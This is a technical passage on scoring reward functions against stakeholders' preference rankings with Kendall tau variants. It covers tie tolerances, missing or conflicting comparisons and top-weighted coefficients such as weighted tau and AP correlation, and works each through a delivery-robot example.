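Tolerances have two drawbacks. First, they can make ties inconsistent. With returns of 0, 3 and 6 and a tolerance of 4, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third do not tie. The pairs can still be counted, but the result is no longer a ranking with shared places. Second, a fixed tolerance makes the score depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward preserves the ordering but doubles every difference, so some ties disappear. Defining ε, or 1/α for Soft-TAC, as a share of the spread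 of returns avoids this. Potential-based shaping does not change the score if it only shifts every return by the same amount.

### Choosing the tolerance from the data

Deutsch and colleagues proposed tie calibration, a way to set ε automatically. They were comparing scores from automatic translation metrics with scores from human raters, who often rated two translations equally. Most metrics produce decimals that never tie, so they could not match a human tie. Tie calibration tries different values of ε for each metric and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy, (P + Z)/N.

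The robot example illustrates the procedure, using the stakeholder who ties B, C and D and the bottom-swap returns of 10, 8, 6, 0, −60 and −50. Only the values of ε at which another pair becomes tied need testing.

| Tolerance ε | Pairs that become tied | Correct pairs out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 11 |
| 2 | A–B, B–C | 11 |
| 4 | A–C | 10 |
| 6 | C–D | 11 |
| 8 | B–D | 12 |
| 10 | A–D, E–F | 11 |

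Calibration picks ε = 8, which gives an accuracy of 80%. The reward function now correctly reproduces all three of the stakeholder's ties, but it also wrongly ties A with B and with C. Accuracy has risen by only one pair out of 15, and the tolerance was fitted to those same 15 pairs, so it would be unwise to read anything into the gain. If the stakeholder had no ties, no tolerance could be more accurate than ε = 0, because every tie the reward function produced would be a mistake.

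Calibration also changes only the score, so a robot trained on these returns would still count an 8-point difference in full. An engineer should be able to explain why differences below ε don't matter for the task, and the fact that ε maximised the accuracy doesn't explain this.

### What translation researchers have done since

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks automatic metrics every year by how well they match human judgments. It adopted accuracy with tie calibration in 2023, and a dispute about fairness soon followed.

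Perrella, Proietti and colleagues argued in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2024) that calibration favours metrics with continuous scores over those with a few fixed values. They added tiny random noise to the scores of GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, two metrics that give whole-number penalties. The noise was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores, so it could only break ties at random. In a fair test, the noisy copies should rank no higher than the originals.

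The noisy copies did significantly better when the human raters had few ties. With all human ties removed from the Chinese-to-English test set, the noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second among the metrics compared, and the original second to last. Adjusting ε can give a continuous metric as many or as few ties as needed, but it cannot remove the ties already present in whole-number scores. The best ε for both original metrics stayed at exactly 0 until 39% of the human pairs were ties. This problem arises in practice, since the share of human ties in WMT test sets ranged from about 15% to 53%.

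The sparse robot reward had the same problem on a small scale, when noise raised its expected accuracy from 33% to 67%. Using calibrated accuracy to compare a pass-or-fail reward with a learned neural network would give the network an advantage unrelated to the stakeholder's wishes.

Choosing ε on held-out data avoids fitting it to the test data but can introduce a new bias. Perrella and colleagues set aside 20% of the test set for calibration and varied the share of human ties in that portion. The ranking of metrics was unstable, and continuous metrics fell in the ranking when the calibration portion and the rest of the test set had very different shares of ties. For a stakeholder check, the calibration pairs should therefore at least resemble the test pairs in how often the person says "equal".

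Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) later raised a different objection in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, that calibrated accuracy ignores the size of differences, so many trivial errors can outweigh a few serious ones. They tested this with artificial metrics that each detected one category of translation error perfectly. A good test should give higher scores to metrics that detect the errors human raters penalise heavily. The rank correlation between a metric's score and the average penalty for the errors it detected was 0.30 under calibrated accuracy and 0.74 under their alternative, a Pearson correlation computed on the differences within pairs.

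Like any Pearson correlation, their measure requires numerical scores from both the reward function and the stakeholder, so it can be used only if the stakeholder rates each trajectory, for example from 0 to 100. Dilanni and Deutsch also found it more sensitive to a single extreme score than calibrated accuracy is, and reward functions with a huge crash penalty produce such scores.

WMT kept tie calibration in 2025 for scoring individual passages, according to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. To compare whole translation systems, it used soft pairwise accuracy, which needs no tolerance. This method estimates how certain it is that one system beats another, once from the human scores and once from the metric's scores, and gives the metric credit when the two levels of certainty match. A near-tie shows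 up as low certainty. The method would also work for reward functions when each item is an agent with many recorded runs and the stakeholder has rated those runs, because the engineer can then estimate certainty from the spread of the rewards and of the ratings. With only one run per item, there is no spread, so the engineer has to choose a tolerance and report it with the score.

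## Partial orders, missing comparisons and several stakeholders

Six robot runs make 15 pairs, but 20 runs make 190. Few people will compare that many, so some pairs go unanswered. Other pairs get conflicting answers because stakeholders want different things. The score depends on how the engineer treats both kinds of pair.

### Why a pair may have no answer

Often a pair has no recorded order because nobody asked the stakeholder about it or the stakeholder skipped it. In a missing comparison like this, the stakeholder probably has a preference, and one more question would reveal it.

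A person may also watch both clips and declare them incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. Asking more questions won't produce an ordering for such a pair. Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011), in *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances*, liken these pairs to apples and oranges. Slightly improving one option helps distinguish incomparability from a tie. If the slow delivery (B) and the return without delivering (D) are exactly equal, a slightly faster B should beat D, but if they are incomparable, it may not.

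A bucket order is a ranking of tied groups, so every pair of items is either ordered or tied. Ties are transitive, so if A equals B and B equals D, then A equals D. Incomparability need not be transitive, because a person can find both A and B incomparable with D and still prefer A to B.

In a top-k list, the stakeholder names only the best k runs, in order. Someone who lists A, B and C has ordered those three and placed each above D, E and F, which settles 12 of the 15 pairs but leaves the last three runs unordered. *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings* (Bansal and Fernández-Baca, 2008) treats the unlisted items as one tied group at the bottom. That is risky for a safety check, because a stakeholder who simply didn't rank E and F is recorded as judging that getting stuck is exactly as bad as knocking a person over.

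### Stated pairs and implied pairs

The TAC scores only the compared pairs. This works if the missing pairs are much like the compared ones, but it can mislead if people skip the hard pairs or the engineer shows them only the interesting clips.

Calculating tau only from the pairs the stakeholder was asked about can also leave out preferences implied by their answers. Suppose the stakeholder prefers A to B and B to C, and nobody asks about A and C. A reward function that ranks them C, A, B gets the first pair right and the second wrong, so tau is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. But Muslimani and colleagues assume that the person's preferences are transitive, so the two answers imply that A beats C. The reward function gets this pair wrong too, and including it lowers tau to (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33.

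Adding every implied pair gives the transitive closure. It makes the biggest difference when a person has compared only neighbours in the ranking. Suppose a stakeholder prefers A over B, B over C, C over D, D over E and E over F. The bottom-swap reward function, which reverses only E and F, gets four of these five pairs right. A far worse reward function, which ranks F first and leaves the other five in order, also gets four right, so both score 0.60. The five answers imply the other ten pairs. On all 15, the bottom-swap function scores 0.87 and the other one 0.33.

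The closure can also multiply mistakes. Suppose a person's true order is A, B, C, D, E, F, and they rank the first three runs one day and the last three another, then compare A with F to link the two groups. The correct answer, A over F, implies no further pairs. If they press the wrong button, F over A implies that D, E and F all beat A, B and C, so all nine pairs between the groups are wrong. A reward function that orders all six runs correctly would then score 0.60 on the five stated pairs and −0.20 on the full 15. Asking directly about a few of the implied pairs is a quick way to catch such errors.

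"Equal" answers that mean "too close to judge" don't belong in the transitive closure, because A may be too close to B and B too close to C to judge, while A and C clearly differ.

### Preference cycles

Sometimes a person's answers contradict each other. If someone prefers run A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can match all three answers, because A's return would have to be higher than itself. A ranking without ties matches at most two of them, so tau-a cannot exceed (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Tying two or all three of the runs gives a tau-a of 0.

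If a person's answers contain a cycle, their transitive closure implies both A over B and B over A. The engineer should look for cycles before taking the closure and ask the person about those pairs again. A cycle may be a mistake, or the person may have judged one pair on speed and another on the state of the box.

If the cycle remains, the score should appear beside the highest tau that any ordering could reach. With a cycle among A, B and C and consistent answers on the other 12 robot pairs, that maximum is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87, because every ordering contradicts at least one answer. Computing the maximum requires finding the fewest answers an ordering can contradict, which is hard for large sets, but a computer can do it easily for a dozen runs.

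### Trying every complete order

The engineer can also work out how much the missing comparisons could change tau. If the stakeholder has a complete order in mind, it must be one of the orders consistent with the answers so far, so the engineer can compute tau against each of these and report the lowest, highest and average. A single comparison among six runs, for example, leaves 360 of the 720 possible strict orders. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) similarly models incomplete rankings as complete rankings from which some process has removed items.

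Suppose the engineer thought the clip of run E, in which the robot got stuck, was dull and never showed it to the stakeholder. The stakeholder ranks the other five runs A, B, C, D, F. Run E could belong in any of six places in that ranking.

| Reward function | Tau on the 10 judged pairs | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-swap | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Bottom-swap | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

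The bottom-swap function gets a perfect score on the judged pairs because its only mistake involves E. The range of 0.33 to 1.00 better reflects what the engineer knows. The average is weaker evidence because it treats all six places as equally likely, and few people would expect a stuck robot to rank first.

An engineer comparing two reward functions should compare their scores one complete order at a time, because their ranges can overlap even when one function never scores lower than the other. The two ranges here overlap, but the bottom-swap function scores at least as high as the top-swap function for every place that E might take, and it scores higher if E belongs last.

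*Exact Bounds of Spearman's footrule in the Presence of Missing Data* (Zeng, Adams and Bodenham, 2025) applies the same idea to Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each item moves between two rankings. The paper shows that dropping incomplete items or filling in guesses biases the result except in special cases, such as when the gaps are completely random. The bias can matter even when only 5% to 10% of the data are missing. The paper's bounds need no assumption about why data are missing, but they widen quickly. A test for association based on them typically had good power only when fewer than 15% of the items lacked a value in either ranking, a limit that one unseen run out of six (17%) would exceed.

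Computing the bounds can also be slow. Brandenburg and colleagues give a fast method for rankings made up of tied groups. For general partial orders, they prove that finding the closest consistent order is NP-complete and that the corresponding problem for the furthest order is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. A stakeholder check with a dozen runs is small enough to solve exactly.

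All of this assumes that a complete order exists. If the stakeholder has declared two runs incomparable, the pair has no unknown order for the range to cover, so it makes more sense to leave the pair out.

### A fixed charge for unresolved pairs

Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, wanted to compare the first pages of results from different search engines. Their distance adds 1 for each pair that the two lists put in opposite orders. If one list orders a pair and the other contains neither item, it adds a fixed penalty p between 0 and 1. An item on a list counts as ahead of any item not on it. (Lists with different items come up again under rank-biased overlap.)

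For a reward function without ties, let Q be the number of discordant pairs, as before, and U the number of pairs that the stakeholder has left unresolved. On the scale of tau, the score is

1 − 2(Q + pU) / N

Suppose the stakeholder lists only A, B and C. The bottom-swap function has no discordant pairs and three unresolved ones, so it scores 1.00 with p = 0, 0.80 with p = ½ and 0.60 with p = 1. These are the highest, average and lowest values of tau over all six ways of ordering D, E and F. Fagin and colleagues prove that, for two top-k lists, p = 0 (which they call optimistic) always gives the smallest distance and p = ½ (neutral) gives the average.

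These equalities can fail for other partial orders. When E is the unseen run, the top-swap function scores 0.53 with p = ½, although its average is 0.62. With p = 1 it scores 0.20, although its lowest possible tau is 0.33. Penalizing all five unresolved pairs in full assumes that E ranks above D and below F, which is impossible because the stakeholder ranked D above F.

The choice of p often doesn't change which reward function scores highest, because all reward functions without ties have the same U and the penalty lowers their scores equally. The choice does matter if the engineer rejects every reward function below some fixed score.

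Bansal and Fernández-Baca describe a later version of the distance that adds p for each pair tied in only one of the two rankings. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) uses it with p = ½ to compare rankings of AI agents. With p below ½, the distance would violate the triangle inequality. The distance from "A over B" to "B over A" is 1, but going through a tie would give a total of 2p, which is less than 1.

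### Coefficients built for incomplete rankings

In 2002 Emond and Mason proposed a coefficient that also counts a one-sided tie as half a reversal. With Z for the pairs that both sides tie, their formula comes to

tau_x = (P − Q + Z) / N

This is tau-a with credit for matching ties, so a reward function that copies the stakeholder's ordering exactly always scores 1. It is a rescaled form of the Kemeny distance between rankings. According to *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026), Kemeny and Snell proved that no other distance satisfies their axioms, one of which is that relabelling the items must not change the result.

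Emond and Mason suggested that tau_x could handle incomplete rankings by giving 0 to any pair with an unranked item. Yoo, Escobedo and Skolfield (2018), in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings*, object that those pairs still count in the denominator. If the stakeholder has not ranked E, a reward function that orders the other five runs as the stakeholder does scores 10/15, or 0.67. Their coefficient divides by the number of pairs that both the stakeholder and the reward function have ranked, which gives 1.

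Which of the two scores is right depends on how we interpret an unranked item. Yoo and colleagues take what they call a neutral view, in which such an item carries no information about the person's preferences. On the opposing view, which they call epistemic, the person does have a preference about E, so a perfect score would be premature. The epistemic view seems wiser for a safety check, because the reward function may fail on the unseen runs.

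If there are no ties and the only gaps are items left entirely unranked, the coefficient of Yoo and colleagues equals tau on the stated pairs. It cannot record a single missing pair. If a stakeholder prefers both A and B to C but has not compared A with B, all three runs need a rank, so the ranks must record either a preference between A and B or a tie.

### Combining several stakeholders

Muslimani and colleagues leave tasks with several experts to future work, so an engineer has to choose how to combine their scores. Suppose an office manager ranks the robot's runs from A to F. A fire officer agrees on 13 of the 15 pairs but prefers B to A because slow robots are safer, and F to E because the stuck robot blocks an escape route.

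A reward function that strictly orders a disputed pair agrees with one person and disagrees with the other, so the pair adds nothing to the sum of their scores. No strict ordering can therefore average more than 13/15, or 0.87.

| Reward function's order | Manager | Fire officer | Mean | Minimum | Unanimous pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E F | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| B A C D F E | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
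| B A C D E F (top-swap) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| A B C D F E (bottom-swap) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The mean is the same for all four orders. It can also be high even when the reward function serves one person badly. If nine stakeholders' orderings match the reward function's exactly and a tenth's is the exact reverse, the mean is still 0.80.

The minimum reveals that tenth person's score of −1. In the table, it is highest for the two compromises, which both match each stakeholder on one of the disputed pairs. The compromises are not equivalent, though, since the top-swap order agrees with the fire officer on delivery speed and with the manager on whether a blocked corridor is worse than an injury, and the bottom-swap order does the opposite. A single careless rater can also strongly affect the minimum, since someone who answers at random will pull it towards 0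 for every good reward function.

Pooling everyone's pairs into one tau, unlike averaging each person's tau, gives more weight to people who answer more questions. If a reward function agrees with all 90 answers from one person and none of the 10 from another, the pooled tau is 0.80 and the average of their two taus is 0.

Ties can raise tau-b here too. A reward function that ties A with B and E with F has a tau-b of 13/√(13 × 15) = 0.93 with each stakeholder's ordering, although its tau-a stays at 0.87. The robot will still have to choose between the tied options when it faces them.

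### Agreement with an aggregate ordering

The engineer could instead merge the stakeholders' orderings into one and score the reward function against that. A common choice is the median ranking, which *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (2015) defines as the ranking whose average tau_x with the individual rankings is highest. Finding it is NP-hard in general, but six runs have only 4,683 possible rankings, including ties, so a computer can check them all.

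For the manager and the fire officer, nine rankings tie for best, because A can rank above, below or level with B, and E can rank above, below or level with F. A reward function that ranks the runs from A to F scores from 0.73 to 1.00, depending on which of the nine the software returns. Yoo and colleagues advise finding all the best rankings because reporting only one would be arbitrary.

The treatment of unranked items can also change the consensus ranking. In an example by Yoo and colleagues, ten judges each compare only two of five items, and their answers all fit the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. An eleventh judge ranks all five in reverse. Because tau_x gives fuller rankings more influence, two rankings tie as the consensus, and their taus with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are −0.2 and −0.6. With the rescaled coefficient, each judge's score can range from −1 to 1 however many items that judge ranked,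 and the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 scores higher than both.

### Unanimous pairs and majority cycles

Scoring only the unanimous pairs avoids merging anyone's preferences. All four reward functions in the table score 1.00 on the 13 pairs that the manager and the fire officer agree about, so none orders a pair in a way that both would reject. These pairs cannot form a cycle if each person's ordering is transitive. But the method leaves out E and F, the dispute that most needs settling before anyone trains the robot. The number of unanimous pairs also tends to fall as more people join, so the score should come with that number and a list of the disputed pairs.

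Majority votes can form cycles even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three stakeholders rank three runs A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the engineer scores a reward function against these majority preferences, its score can't exceed 0.33, just as with one person's cycle. Its mean tau with the three people can't exceed 0.11. The order A, B, C reaches that limit, with individual scores of 1, −0.33 and −0.33. The stakeholders don't all agree on any pair, so the engineer can't use unanimous pairs instead. *A consensus set for the aggregation of partial rankings* (2025) notes that tables of pairwise preferences typically fail to be transitive, so it is worth checking for cycles before attributing a low score to the reward function.

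### How often people agree with each other

These scores can be compared with how often people agree with each other. Ma and colleagues measured this for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They took ten groups of five trained agents and paired the agents within each group, which made 100 pairs of recorded drives. Ten people who knew the game each judged 20 to 30 pairs, and at least two people judged every pair. The judges agreed with each other 78.5% of the time, which corresponds to a tau of 2 × 0.785 − 1 = 0.57.

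An AI model that received both video and driving data agreed with the human judges 74.1% of the time, a tau of 0.48. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63.0%, a tau of 0.26. Ma and colleagues suggest viewing the human rate as an upper bound for the model.

A model or a reward function could agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose a share s of people, at least half, prefers one run of a pair. Two people picked at random agree with probability s² + (1 − s)². A reward function that sides with the majority agrees with a random person with probability s, which is never lower. If every pair in the racing study were equally divisive, 78.5% agreement would mean that s is about 88%, and a reward function could reach a tau of 0.76. If people were instead unanimous on 57% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, no reward function could exceed a tau of 0.57. The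 highest achievable tau therefore lies between 0.57 and 0.76, as long as the majority preferences contain no cycle.

A reward function with a tau of 0.60 on data like these may be close to the best possible. Against one person's consistent ranking, the same score would mean it orders one pair in five wrongly. How often people agree also depends on the pairs, since they will agree more often about a delivery and an injury than about two deliveries a few seconds apart. An engineer therefore can't use the agreement rate from a racing game, and should have a second person judge some of the same robot runs.

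## Kendall coefficients that weight the top of the ranking

Tau gives the top-swap and bottom-swap reward functions the same score, 0.87, because it counts every pair equally. A weighted Kendall coefficient counts some pairs more than others. Many of these coefficients come from research on search engines, where users mostly see the first few results, so the extra weight usually goes to the top. For the delivery robot, weighting the top gives the bottom-swap function, which ranks an injury above getting stuck, a higher score than the top-swap function.

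### Attaching a weight to each pair

Let rᵢ be the return of trajectory i, and let sᵢ be a number for its place in the stakeholder's ordering, with larger numbers for better trajectories. The function sgn(x) is 1 if x is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. Multiplying two of these signs gives 1 for a concordant pair, −1 for a discordant pair and 0 for a tie, so the sum over all pairs is P − Q:

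⟨r, s⟩ = Σ sgn(rᵢ − rⱼ) sgn(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, starts from a definition of tau that Kendall gave in 1945:

tau = ⟨r, s⟩ / √(⟨r, r⟩ ⟨s, s⟩)

This formula is tau-b in another notation, because ⟨r, r⟩ and ⟨s, s⟩ count the pairs that r and s each leave untied. It has the same form as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths.

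Vigna's weighted tau multiplies every term in all three sums by a weight w(i, j) that is never negative. Ties drop out of the denominator just as they do in tau-b, a choice that, as Corsi and Urbano point out, Vigna made without saying so. The score still runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, the formula reduces to

tau_w = (weight of concordant pairs − weight of discordant pairs) / total weight

Vigna recommends additive hyperbolic weights. Each trajectory gets a weight of 1/rank, and the weight of a pair is the sum of its two members' weights. Each of the robot's six trajectories belongs to five pairs, so the total weight is 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 12.25. The top-swap function reverses A and B, a pair with a weight of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5:

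(10.75 − 1.5) / 12.25 = 0.76

The bottom-swap function reverses E and F, whose pair weighs only 1/5 + 1/6 = 0.37:

(11.88 − 0.37) / 12.25 = 0.94

Top weighting also raises the score of the sparse reward function that gives a reward only for A, from a tau-b of 0.58 to √(6.45/12.25) = 0.73. The five pairs it orders correctly all include A, the top-ranked trajectory, and they carry 6.45 of the 12.25 units of weight.

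Some weighting schemes ignore part of the ranking. For example, an engineer who cares only about the best three runs could give D, E and F a weight of 0. The pair E–F then has no weight, so the bottom-swap function gets a perfect score. Piek and Petrov (2024), in *On a weighted generalization of Kendall's tau distance*, prove that the corresponding distance for fixed pair weights is 0 for some two different rankings if even one pair has zero weight. A perfect score therefore proves that two orderings are identical only if every pair has a positive weight.

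### Adding or multiplying, and how fast weights should fall

The weight of a pair could also be the product of its members' weights. Vigna's main objection is that a product barely penalizes exchanging the first and last items in a long list. With 1,000 items, the first and last have a product of 0.001, about the same as the items at ranks 31 and 32, while their sum is 1.001. Even with six runs, multiplying gives both A–F and B–C a weight of 1/6, so confusing an injury with the best delivery counts the same as confusing a slow delivery with a scuffed box. Adding gives A–F a weight of 1.17 and B–C a weight of 0.83.

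The other choice is how quickly a trajectory's weight falls with its rank. LAW's *Class WeightedTau*, the documentation for Vigna's software, lists a slower logarithmic option, 1/ln(rank − 1 + e) when ranks start at 1, and a faster quadratic option, 1/rank². The robot scores change as follows.

| Weight of a pair | Top-swap | Bottom-swap |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (ordinary tau) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Sum of logarithmic weights | 0.82 | 0.90 |
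| Sum of 1/rank | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Sum of 1/rank² | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Product of 1/rank | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Product of 1/rank² | 0.13 | 0.996 |

*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights in the last row because its main goal is to identify the best of many AI models without paying people to assess all of them equally. In the robot example, these weights give the single pair A–B 44% of the total weight. The paper also links the weights to data collection. If the scores are equally noisy for every model and the weights are 1/rank², the best plan is to evaluate each model with a probability proportional to 1/rank.

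Vigna's argument for 1/rank concerns long lists. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so lower items keep some collective influence. The sum of 1/rank² never exceeds 1.65, so the first item always has more than 60% of the total. Lombardo (2025), in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, mentions that 1/rank has the opposite drawback, since any one item's relative contribution shrinks towards zero as the list grows, which some applications may not want. With six or twenty runs, neither effect matters much, and the engineer can look at how much weight each pair has.

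### The evidence from Wikipedia

Vigna tested the coefficients on the links between about four million pages of the English Wikipedia. Several formulas, called centrality scores, use links to estimate how important a page is. The simplest is indegree, the number of links to a page. It produces many ties because over half a million pages have exactly one incoming link.

Two of the other scores use the distance, in clicks, to a page from every page that can reach it. Closeness is 1 divided by the sum of those distances, and harmonic centrality is the sum of 1 divided by each distance. A page that only one neighbour can reach has a closeness of 1, which is far higher than that of a page millions of others can reach. Its harmonic centrality is also 1, which is very low for that measure.

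The top 20 Wikipedia pages by harmonic centrality included the United States, France and World War II, while the top 20 by closeness included a rural district in Iran, a remix album and many lists of members of parliament. The two lists shared no pages, yet the unweighted tau between the two scores was 0.92, the highest of any pair in the study's Wikipedia comparison. Indegree and PageRank shared 18 of their top 20 pages but had a tau of only 0.75.

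With additive hyperbolic weights, the first figure fell to 0.28 and the second rose to 0.95. Logarithmic weights barely changed the two figures, giving 0.91 and 0.76. Quadratic weights had too strong an effect. They gave a coefficient of 1.00 for every pair among indegree, PageRank and Katz's index (another link-based score), so the coefficient no longer distinguished these scores.

Both unweighted figures are correct. Tau is high for harmonic centrality and closeness because they order 89% of the pages almost identically. The low value for indegree and PageRank came largely from obscure pages. Among pages with only one or two incoming links, their tau was 0.31. Vigna judged the weighted coefficient by looking at the top of each list, which he concedes is anecdotal evidence, and a top-weighted coefficient is bound to do well on that test. The study does establish that switching from an unweighted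 to a weighted coefficient can reverse a conclusion about which scores are interchangeable.

The weighted version also revealed a new correlation, a tau of 0.65 between PageRank and closeness, although closeness scored below 0.3 with every other measure. Vigna traced this to both formulas giving surprisingly high ranks to groups of pages that the main part of Wikipedia does not link to.

### AP correlation

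Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, approached top weighting differently, starting from average precision, a standard measure of search results. To compute it, one finds, at each relevant document, the share of documents down to that point that are relevant, then averages those shares. Early mistakes lower more of the shares than late ones do, so they reduce the average more.

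For a reward check, the same idea means going down the reward function's ranking. Let C(i) be the number of trajectories above position i that the stakeholder also ranks above the trajectory at that position. With n trajectories and no ties,

p′ = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1), for i from 2 to n

AP correlation = 2p′ − 1

The quantity p′ is the probability that the stakeholder agrees with the order of two trajectories, the first drawn at random from all but the top one and the second drawn at random from those ranked above the first. Ordinary tau has the same form, but its probability is for a pair drawn at random from the whole list.

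The top-swap function ranks the robot's trajectories B, A, C, D, E, F. At position 2, the only trajectory above A is B, which the stakeholder ranks below A, so the share is 0. The share is 1 at the other four positions, so p′ = 4/5 and the AP correlation is 0.60. The bottom-swap function's only error is at position 6, where four of the five trajectories above E belong there, so p′ = (4 + 4/5)/5 = 0.96 and the AP correlation is 0.92.

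AP correlation is a weighted Kendall coefficient in which each pair has weight 1/(i − 1), where i is the position of its lower member. The position of the upper member makes no difference, so the pair in positions 1 and 6 weighs as much as the pair in positions 5 and 6. With additive hyperbolic weights, the first pair weighs about three times as much as the second.

If errors are equally likely everywhere in the list, AP correlation equals tau on average. It is lower than tau when errors are more common towards the top and higher when they are more common towards the bottom. Comparing the two coefficients gives a rough idea of where the errors are, but Yilmaz and colleagues warn that some patterns of error can make AP correlation lower than tau even when errors don't become steadily less common down the list.

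They demonstrated this with data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), whose organisers rank competing search systems. One money-saving method judges only the first document that each system returns. At the eighth conference, its ranking of systems had a tau of 0.73 with the full ranking. Tau was 0.96 among the ten worst systems but −0.38 among the ten best, so the method put most pairs of top systems in the wrong order. AP correlation over the whole list was 0.61. Reversing both rankings left tau unchanged but raised AP correlation to 0.76.

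Two rankings can disagree about the best system even when their tau is above 0.9, the rule-of-thumb threshold for treating them as effectively equivalent. At the seventh conference, a ranking produced from relevance judgments based on a single search run had a tau of 0.95 with the official ranking, but the system it placed first was eleventh in the official ranking. The AP correlation between the two rankings was 0.86.

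The same issue arose when researchers began using language models to judge search results. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) reports competitive tau values but significantly lower AP correlation and rank-biased overlap, a measure based on shared items. It concludes that the models' judgments could not identify the best systems. Weak systems explain part of the high tau. In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), tau was 0.89 over 75 systems and fell to 0.84 without the worst 15, which any method could recognise as poor.

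Obviously bad robot runs inflate the agreement scores in a reward check in the same way, and top weighting reduces the effect without removing it. If an engineer adds four runs that everyone ranks last and in the same order, the top-swap function's tau rises from 0.87 to 0.96, its weighted tau from 0.76 to 0.89 and its AP correlation from 0.60 to 0.78, although the function still ranks the best two runs in the wrong order.

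### AP correlation with ties

The original AP correlation assumes that neither ranking has ties. *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) presents two versions that allow ties, modelled on tau-a and tau-b.

Their a-version treats the stakeholder's strict ranking as the truth and averages AP correlation over every way of breaking the reward function's ties. A formula gives this average without listing them all. In their six-item example, the six ways of breaking a three-way tie give values from 0.09 to 0.32, so the coefficient is their mean, 0.21. The sparse robot reward scores 0.46, higher than its tau-a of 0.33, because the one thing it gets right is at the top of the ranking.

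The b-version is for two rankings of equal standing. It is the average of two coefficients, one computed down each ranking, with every item compared only with those above its tied group. For the sparse reward, the coefficient is 1.00 down the reward function's ranking and −0.09 down the stakeholder's, so the b-version is also 0.46.

That second figure looks too low, and the cause is how the formula handles a pair that only the other ranking ties. Urbano and Marrero want such a pair to be neither rewarded nor penalised. Their formula adds 0 to the count of correct pairs but keeps the pair in the denominator, so after the final step, 2p′ − 1, the pair lowers the coefficient as much as a reversal would. Adding 0.5 instead would be neutral. With that change, the sparse reward would score 0.73, and the paper's own example of the b-version would rise from 0.14 to 0.28. The b-version can penalise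 a reward function with many ties this heavily.

### Whose ranks set the weights

A weight based on rank depends on which ranking supplies the rank. The two robot swaps don't show the effect of this choice because A and B fill the first two places in both rankings, and E and F the last two. The choice matters when an item moves many places. For example, one reward function might rank F, the injury, first and leave the other runs in order, and another might rank A, the fast delivery, last.

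| Coefficient | F moved to first | A moved to last |
|---|---|---|
| Tau | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Weighted tau, stakeholder's ranks | 0.49 | −0.05 |
| Weighted tau, reward function's ranks | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| Weighted tau, average of the two | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| AP correlation, down the reward function's ranking | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| AP correlation, down the stakeholder's ranking | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| AP correlation, average of the two | 0.34 | 0.34 |

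Weights based on the stakeholder's ranks give F little weight wherever the reward function puts it, while weights based on the reward function's ranks give every pair that includes F a large weight, because F is at the top of that ranking. AP correlation is asymmetric for this reason. Yilmaz and colleagues go down the ranking under test and use the other as the reference, so exchanging the two rankings can change the score. When neither ranking is the reference, they recommend averaging the two directions. Vigna also averages them when there is no outside information about which items are important.

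Common software also averages by default. The weightedtau function in the Python library SciPy computes the coefficient with additive hyperbolic weights from each list in turn and returns the mean. Setting its rank option to None takes the weights from the first list only. In the documentation's five-item example, the coefficient is −0.42 with weights from one list and −0.72 with weights from the other. LAW also averages unless the user supplies a reference ranking. An engineer who reports "weighted tau" with default settings has therefore treated the stakeholder and the reward function as equals, perhaps unintentionally.

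A second mistake is entering numbers that run in the wrong direction. SciPy gives the most weight to the largest scores, which is right for returns, but stakeholders usually give the best item rank 1. If an engineer enters both orderings as ranks, the bottom of the ranking gets the most weight, and the two coefficients in the robot example swap, to 0.94 for the top-swap function and 0.76 for the bottom-swap function. Entering one ordering as ranks and the other as returns makes a good reward function look terrible, but that error is easy to notice.

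This mistake may already be in the literature. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the accuracy of components in two language models, and reverses the sign of every accuracy on the stated grounds that weighted tau ranks its inputs in ascending order. If the calculation used SciPy's default, reversing the signs shifted the emphasis from the most accurate components to the least accurate. The R package ircor, which provides AP correlation and both tie-aware versions, also expects scores by default. According to R-universe, users who enter ranks must set its "decreasing" option to FALSE. In any software, comparing the effect of a swap at the top of a short list with that of a swap at the bottom will show which end gets more weight.

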